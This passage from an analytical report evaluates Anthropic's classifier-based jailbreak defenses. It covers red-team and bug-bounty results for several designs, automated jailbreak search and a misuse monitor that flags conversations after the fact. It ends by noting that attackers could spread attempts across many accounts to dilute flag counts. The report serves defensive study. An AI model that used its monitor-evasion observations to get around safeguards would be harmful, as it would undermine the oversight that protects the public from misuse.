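| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

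The design with the probe had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and at most one about 12 percent of the time. At the rate of the two-stage design without a probe, the same number of attempts would uncover at most one about half the time. The results therefore don't establish that the probe made the system harder to break. Its clearest benefit is reducing the additional computation, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at roughly 1 percent on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

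Anthropic also reports that the new system cut refusals by 87 percent, but that drop is measured from the 0.38 percent refusal rate published for the original classifiers. Refusals fell by about a third from the first design in the table, which had a rate of 0.073 percent, and the two designs in between had lower refusal rates than the final one.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one strategy that worked on all eight questions. Nobody found one for the two-stage design without a probe during its reward program either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who is searching and with what resources. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government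 testers in the United States and Britain have also examined several versions of the classifiers.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The red-teaming did not test this separately, because participants faced the probe and the classifier together. The probe's own results come from static data. The adaptive results for SaP and for BarrierSteer on Gemma are a reason to be cautious about the argument.

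### Stronger searches and further layers of defense

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programs combined. In October, it reported that an automated system had met this goal. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the human programs.

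智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, describes a program in which participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, with weaker ones for three others. Low discovery rates in human testing may therefore greatly understate what a better-equipped adversary could find. But Anthropic can now find weaknesses faster and use them to improve the classifiers.

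A developer can also accept more false alarms. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model with stronger cyber abilities, and this margin blocks some benign requests. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than for Fable 5 at launch, but the safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Another layer of defense detects misuse after the model has responded. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the safety of each conversation it has just taken part in. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94 percent of those it labeled high priority. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which may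 itself be wrong. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

A false-positive rate of 1 percent would be high for a filter that blocks requests, but it is more acceptable for a monitor that selects conversations for review. Repeated attempts also give the monitor more chances to flag an attacker. If it flags each attempt independently with a probability of only 5 percent, it has a 99 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 attempts. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, an innocent user with 100 conversations would also have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so the monitor has to use the number of flags on each account. An attacker could weaken this protection by spreading the attempts over many accounts.
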